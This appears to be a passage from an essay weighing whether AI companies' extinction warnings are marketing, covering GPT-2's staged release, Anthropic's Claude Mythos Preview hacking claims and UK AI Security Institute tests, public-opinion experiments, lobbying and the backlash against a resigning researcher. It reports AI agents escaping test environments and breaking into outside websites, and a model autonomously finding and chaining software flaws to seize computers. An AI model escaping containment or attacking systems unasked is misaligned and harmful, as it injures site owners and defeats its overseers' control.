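However, academic papers cannot show why companies issue warnings, and only one of the 81 dealt directly with the interests of big technology companies. The sample also omits the preprints and technical reports in which AI safety researchers publish much of their work, and the search took place before AI agents had begun breaking into real websites. The authors credit the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, along with Vance, with bringing concern about existential risk to the centre of American policy. That reading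 is doubtful, since Vance opened his Paris speech by saying he had not come to talk about safety.

The review shows that a reader should not accept an argument about extinction just because it appeared in a respectable journal. But a weak paper by a philosopher with no shares in an AI company is poor evidence that warnings about AI are marketing.

### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back in 2019

Companies have twice drawn wide attention by withholding a model they considered dangerous. In both cases, outsiders could later compare the warning with what happened.

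OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that continued whatever text a user gave it, on 14 February 2019. OpenAI said people could use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or produce spam and abuse in bulk. The company published a much smaller version and withheld the full model, calling the decision an experiment.

At first, outsiders could only read samples that OpenAI had chosen and try the small model, though some journalists saw the full model at work. Several AI researchers complained that this limited access produced frightening headlines while preventing scientists from testing the claim.

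OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and shared its work with researchers at four institutions. In August two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full model, which they said took about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the original in November. By then, people surveyed by researchers at Cornell had rated the credibility of the full model's writing at 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

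The delay cannot explain why misuse remained hard to find after November, when anyone could download the model. GPT-2's text often became incoherent after a few paragraphs, so a propagandist had little reason to prefer it to a cheap human writer. Machine-written text is also difficult to recognise, so some abuse may have gone unnoticed. The fear was probably premature. In May 2024 OpenAI said that it had stopped five covert influence campaigns that used its newer models, none of which seemed to have gained a significantly larger audience by using them.

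OpenAI gained a great deal of publicity for a model it was not selling. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, five months after the announcement, but nothing on record links the investment to the warning. Microsoft also employed many AI researchers who could judge OpenAI's work. Some evidence suggests the worry was genuine. Alexander writes that Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, constantly told colleagues their work was too dangerous to release. An argument with colleagues is better evidence of someone's beliefs than a press release, though Alexander is a sympathetic narrator.

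### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic said that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so skilled at hacking that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model reportedly had no human guidance when it found nearly all of the flaws that Anthropic described in detail.

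Anthropic supported the claim with examples. Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It had also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times, and had combined several flaws in Linux to take complete control of a computer. Developers had already fixed all of these flaws, so anyone with the right skills could examine them.

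For many of the other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a document that cannot be turned back into it. When Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the text has not changed since April. This prevents the company from inventing a discovery afterwards. But the hash does not show how serious the flaw is, and until publication outsiders had to trust Anthropic's claim that it had found "thousands" of them.

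The model was available to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Some partners had a financial interest in the result, since Amazon and Google had invested in Anthropic and CrowdStrike sells protection against hackers. Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had never before published one for a model it was not selling.

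The best independent test came from the British government's AI Security Institute. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

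The institute cautioned that the test showed Mythos Preview could take over small, poorly protected networks, but not whether it could defeat a well-defended one. The institute had told the model to attack and given it access to the network. The simulated company had no defenders watching, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The model also failed a second simulation, based on industrial equipment.

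Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a month later the institute tested a newer version, which completed the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial simulation in 3 of 10. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* adds that the institute had estimated in February that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold a year. Both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded that trend. Anthropic had therefore not made up the danger to distinguish its own product.

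In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the widely used data transfer program curl, wrote that Mythos had found a single security flaw in his code, and he called the announcement "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". Stenberg did not get to use the model himself. Curl is also an unusually hard test, because in 2025 its developers fixed dozens of bugs that a researcher had found with other AI tools. A model can find very few flaws in a well-maintained program and still find thousands across the world's software.

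The independent developer Simon Willison took the opposite view. A few days before the announcement, he had suspected that the software industry was heading for a reckoning over flaws found by AI, and he thought the problem might justify a huge investment of time and money.

Anthropic gained from the restricted release. It received worldwide publicity and began discussions with American officials about the model. It promised its partners up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 for every million tokens (fragments of words) the model read and $125 for every million it wrote. The British institute allowed 100 million tokens for each simulated attack, which would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 at those prices. The free credits would pay for at least 8,000 such attempts, so they were both a real contribution to security and a generous trial offer to some of the world's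 largest companies. But Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else. In October it opened its most capable models, including a later Mythos, to security professionals who pass its checks.

Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview was good advertising, and it was also largely accurate. The comparison with GPT-2 suggests that the kind of claim a company makes matters. OpenAI had predicted how people would behave once they had a new tool, which could only be checked by waiting. Anthropic described things its model had already done, which a government laboratory could test within weeks. A prediction of human extinction is much more like OpenAI's claim, so Anthropic's accuracy about hacking provides only limited support for its views on extinction.

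### Do extinction warnings distract the public?

In 2023 the journal *Nature* told its readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public discusses risk, responds that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Neither argument shows whether people who hear about extinction worry less about other harms.

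Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 different people. The first recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024. The second, in May, recruited 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third recruited 4,800 Americans in June.

Participants in each experiment read five headlines with short introductions about either AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be.

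The table gives the average change in ratings among people who read the extinction headlines, compared with the control group. The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests some results will look meaningful by chance. The values in the last column are corrected for this, and researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as good evidence of an effect.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Corrected p-value |
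|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
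| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. The only result that suggests distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which did not recur in the larger third experiment. People in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. If anything, reading about extinction slightly increased concern about AI in general.

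These experiments are strong evidence that alarming headlines don't make people worry less about other problems. They are weaker evidence about legislators and editors, who have a fixed number of hearings and front pages. A senator who worries equally about extinction and biased hiring software may still have time for only one bill. The participants also answered immediately after reading the headlines once, whereas the critics are concerned about the effect of months of coverage.

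Evidence about governments is mixed. The European Union delayed its rules on AI in hiring and lending but not those for the most capable models, which reflects the priorities the critics fear. However, the Commission attributed the delay to business costs and late standards, and neither Britain nor the United States cited extinction when it turned its safety institute towards national security in 2025.

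### Does it matter who gives the warning?

Most research on warnings about AI varies the message but not the messenger. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages for AI campaigners and argued that warnings of extinction had failed to mobilise the public for long. They suggested that people avoid thinking about death and struggle to imagine exponential growth. Concern rose more when messages dealt with jobs, relationships or mental health.

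Coxon's resignation complicates this conclusion. His message was about extinction, and polling by Blue Rose Research suggested that AI's importance to the public rose more in a week than it had in the previous year. People may have listened because he was an insider who had probably given up shares worth millions of dollars. They may also have been reacting to weeks of news coverage, or to recent reports of AI agents hacking websites.

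No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have separated these explanations. Researchers could show everyone the same warning but vary whether it is attributed to a chief executive, a former employee or an academic. To test the advertising charge, they would also have to ask whether the warning made readers think better of the company's product or more willing to invest in the company. Without such a study, nobody knows how much AI companies' warnings help them sell anything. Serazio himself calls AI deeply unpopular, and frightening people is a risky way to market an unpopular product. Investors may react differently from consumers, since they care more about how powerful the technology could become.

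### Would safety rules shut out rivals?

Companies have sometimes asked for rules that could protect them from competitors. In May 2023 Sam Altman proposed to the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. A licence costs roughly the same for a large company as for a small one. If testing a model cost $5 million, a developer with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.05% of it on the test, while one with revenue of $20 million would spend a quarter. Strict rules could also prevent developers from releasing open models, because they cannot control how people use a model that anyone can download.

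However, the main safety laws have thresholds that exempt small developers. Few companies can afford to train a model large enough to reach the European Union's computing threshold, so the duties attached to it would not apply to a start-up with a small model. The companies just behind the leaders are the most likely to suffer, because they have to pay for the same tests with less revenue.

The labs' record does not fit a consistent plan to win such rules. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required safety testing of the largest models and made their developers liable for certain disasters. The Center for AI Safety had helped draft the bill, which focused on the catastrophes Altman had warned about. OpenAI still opposed it, saying that Congress should set the rules, and Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. OpenAI later asked the Trump administration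 for relief from state laws. Anthropic was more favourable to the California bill after lawmakers amended it to meet some of the company's objections.

A company might still support federal rules that it can help write and oppose state rules that it cannot. The experts and former government evaluators interviewed for the ABC News story thought that Anthropic and OpenAI were trying to set the terms of their own safety procedures. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for years. This more modest version of the charge is plausible, and it is easier to check than anyone's motives. A rule that favours the largest companies is bad even if the danger is real, and a legislator can look for such favouritism by asking who would have to comply with a proposed rule, who would choose the auditors, and whether an open or smaller developer could meet it.

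### The case that the concern is independent

Alexander argues that all these stories are false. He first cites experts who have nothing to sell. In 2024, Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted society to give safety research higher priority.

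Researchers used to be less worried. Hoes and Gilardi cite an older survey in which the median estimate was 5%. The questions may have differed between surveys, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer a survey about it. The figures are opinions about an event with no precedent, so they do not measure the risk itself. Researchers can also benefit when their subject seems important. But academics do not get rich when Anthropic's shares rise, and most have no obvious reason to take part in its marketing.

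Alexander also points to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at between 10% and 50%. Bengio also began campaigning. Alexander says neither was affiliated with a major AI company, which is true of Hinton only after he resigned. LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he is not worried. He would have a reason to use fear too if it were an obviously good way to sell AI.

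His next argument is that people rarely invent a marketing campaign years before they have a product. In October 2013, Amodei took part in a discussion of how to prevent superintelligence from destroying humanity, and the 62-page transcript survives. He did not work in the technology industry then, and OpenAI did not exist. In a 2017 podcast, he worried that companies would neglect safety in a race. He also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested that AI laboratories form a coalition. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking, "So how do we raise more money?"

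Finally, Alexander thinks the strategy would be foolish, and the events of autumn 2026 support him. The warnings led to a bill that would ban superintelligence and to demands that developers hire outside auditors. A company that only wanted to impress investors could publish benchmark scores without giving Congress a reason to shut it down. A risky strategy can still work, however. Anthropic's share offering succeeded in November despite this pressure, although that does not show that the warnings helped.

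These arguments refute the claim that AI companies invented the danger to sell their products. They do not refute Serazio's version, because a belief that someone has held since 2013 can still attract investors in 2026. They also do not settle whether companies choose when to publicise their fears. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic and OpenAI saw Coxon's resignation as an opportunity to present themselves as careful leaders just before they needed new capital. The distraction charge does not depend on whether companies are sincere. Neither does the charge of regulatory capture, since a company that sincerely fears AI may still write rules that suit itself.

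### The backlash against Coxon

Coxon was a 28-year-old researcher who wanted a pause in AI development to stop superhuman systems from escaping their makers' control. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that his resignation thread had 173 million views by 25 September. Altman, Amodei and Musk endorsed finding ways to control the pace of development, an idea that more than 1,000 AI lab employees had supported in July.

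The reaction against him began almost immediately. Some critics on the left, such as Seymour, called the warning an advertisement for AI. Critics on the right more often called it an attack on AI and described safety advocates as "doomers", "woke", or tools of effective altruism. The investor David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and Trump dismissed talk of danger to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China. These accusations contradict each other, because a campaign to raise the value of American AI companies would be unlikely to help China overtake them.

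Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts from dozens of accounts that had joined the criticism. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack and found that each became much more common just after the resignation. Many of the busiest accounts had links to the White House, to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or to political groups that oppose AI regulation, such as Leading the Future. Others had no known links to the industry.

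Johnston founded a group that monitors AI companies, so he is not neutral. He also began with accounts that were already attacking safety advocates. A similar search for accounts that praised Coxon would probably have found many people whose organisations depend on grants for AI safety. Johnston concedes that safety groups are well funded too. His data show that people with an interest in avoiding regulation helped to spread the backlash, but not that anyone coordinated it.

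Money from the AI industry supports both sides. Leading the Future, which campaigns against strict AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its early backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, while OpenAI's chief executive was calling for more oversight. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a political group that favours AI safeguards. Most other funding for safety advocates comes from philanthropists, some of whom own shares in AI companies. Rejecting arguments because of who funded them would therefore mean rejecting much of what both sides say.

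### What the word "hype" leaves out

Some critics of the industry think that arguments about hype are a distraction. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a 2024 essay in which Vinsel complains that researchers who speak out about the harms of technology study whatever new invention is getting attention, even when few people use it yet. He would rather they began with people who are suffering and worked back to the cause. By that standard, an article exposing extinction warnings as marketing has the same fault as the warnings, because it gives more attention to technology executives' predictions.

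Calling AI "hype" can also suggest that it does not work, but AI can do harm whether or not it works. The Dutch tax authority's fraud algorithm harmed families because it was unreliable. Shoker's example of military AI is frightening because the systems do work, and armies use them to find and kill people. A critic who only asks whether a product lives up to its advertising could overlook both kinds of harm.

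Present and future dangers are also becoming harder to separate. By October 2026, when Jones wrote that fears of losing control had never come true, AI agents had already escaped from companies' test environments and broken into outside websites. The owners of those websites had to deal with the intrusion even if, as Seymour argues, a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. Shoker includes uncontrolled hacking in a list of neglected present harms, and people who fear extinction cite these same incidents as early evidence for their case.
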